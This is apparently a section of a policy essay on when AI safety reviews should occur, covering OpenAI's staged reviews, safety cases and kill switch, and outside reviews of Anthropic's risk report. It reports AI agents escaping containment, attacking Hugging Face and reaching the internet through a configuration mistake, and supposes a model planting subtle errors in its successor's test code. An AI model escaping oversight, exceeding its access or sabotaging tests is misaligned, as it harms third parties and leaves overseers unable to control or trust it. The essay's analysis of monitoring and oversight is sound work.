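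### Why a check at release can come too late

Most of these laws are based on the assumption that danger begins when outsiders get a product, which is reasonable for a car. But an AI model under test can harm people who have never heard of it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the attack to a test flight that crashes on people who weren't passengers. One of the two models involved had not been released. OpenAI was running both without their usual safeguards, so a check on the public version would have examined a safer product than the one that did the damage.

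A check that begins at release would also not cover a model that a company never releases, and that may be its most worrying one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has an internal system called Model 2 that it doesn't plan to sell.

Internal models can also pass faults on to later products. Transformer reports that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. If a model inserted a subtle error into the code for testing its successor, the successor might pass a test it should have failed. The release review would then rely on a test result that was already wrong. Transformer presents this as a risk and reports no actual case.

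The developer's own staff can also come to depend on a model, and a reviewer who then finds a fault has to persuade colleagues to give up a tool they use every day. A review has to take place before the staff get the model if it is to come before they rely on it.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI now requires a review at that point, but until recently its rules concentrated on release. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only if a model reached the "Critical" level of danger. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that after the Hugging Face attack, the company paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

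Under the new system OpenAI described in November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. In research, staff train and test the model in closed environments. The company relies mostly on containment and monitoring at this stage because it doesn't yet know how the model will behave. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. Once they give it access to real files and services, its own behaviour matters more.

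Researchers also need a safety case before continuing certain kinds of work. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough, and engineers use them for aircraft and nuclear plants. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. By November, every research job in which agents generate output needed an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Only six weeks had passed, so the approved cases may fall well short of what an aviation regulator would accept. OpenAI also approves the cases itself.

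The company has also built a way to stop a job. Each job must get permission from a central service, Control Room, whenever it needs output from a model. If someone withdraws permission, the output stops within 35 seconds. Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down, so a technical failure can't leave the agents running unchecked.

OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack with its new monitoring switched on, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI designed the monitoring after studying this attack, so the replay is weaker evidence of how well it would catch a different kind of attack.

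An incident on 20 September was a better test because nobody had planned it. A model in training used a configuration mistake to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The monitoring caught a containment failure, which is a good argument for having both. But this was only one incident, and any escapes the monitoring missed would not be in the record.

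In that incident, about 18 minutes passed before a person started looking, so the delay in noticing a problem and deciding to act matters far more than the 35 seconds needed to stop a job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and hasn't said how often staff have used it or how many of the alarms were false.

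### What could an outsider establish about Anthropic?

A company can have a sensible rule and fail to apply it. Anthropic requires filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, these filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its *Risk Report* (2026).

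Outside reviewers can look for such gaps only in what they are allowed to see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses one part of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

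The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also saw examples left out of the public report, which made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

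The reviewers could not establish that the models were free of hidden faults. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They couldn't run their own tests or look for evidence outside the report. A conclusion that rests on the models' limited ability also won't hold for long, because the next model will probably be more capable.

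Anthropic's report includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the company's risk assessment. Language models often share errors, so Claude's approval adds little independent evidence about Claude.

METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had much better access because Anthropic supplied extensive private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews dealt with different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access mattered. Outsiders can't fully check the November work either. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's many redactions make this harder, but said that publishing the details could help others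 to speed up. His post is quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

OpenAI has agreed to let in four outside groups, including METR. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms give less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company that expects an embarrassing result could decline to renew them.

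### Cost and delay

Early duties cost money even when a product turns out to be safe. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly to reduce the administrative burden, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. In a December debate, Matt Schruers, head of the American technology trade group CCIA, argued that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small companies and might drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This objection is stronger against broad rules on hiring or health software than against SB 53, which puts its main duties on very large developers.

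The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it's weak evidence of what an early safety test would cost.

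Companies that delay their own products give more concrete examples. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic had a new class of models called Mythos in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that this probably lost the company much of its lead over competitors, and that many companies used the time to secure their systems against AI-assisted attacks. Both companies have an interest in describing their caution as a sacrifice, but a four-month delay is a real one in such a competitive business.

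Delay can also hurt the people a product would have helped. Suppose that a hospital program would prevent 10 deaths a month if it works, and that a proper check takes three months. There is a 10% chance that the program has a fault which would cause 20 deaths a month for two years before anyone noticed. The check then costs 27 lives on average, because nine times out of ten it holds up a sound program for three months. If it always caught the fault, it would save 48 lives on average, a tenth of 480. The check is therefore worthwhile if its chance of catching the fault is more than:

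27 ÷ 48 = about 56%

The numbers are invented, and a regulator would need real ones to decide whether a particular check justifies the delay. No published record shows how many serious faults the EU's conformity assessment or OpenAI's safety reviews catch.
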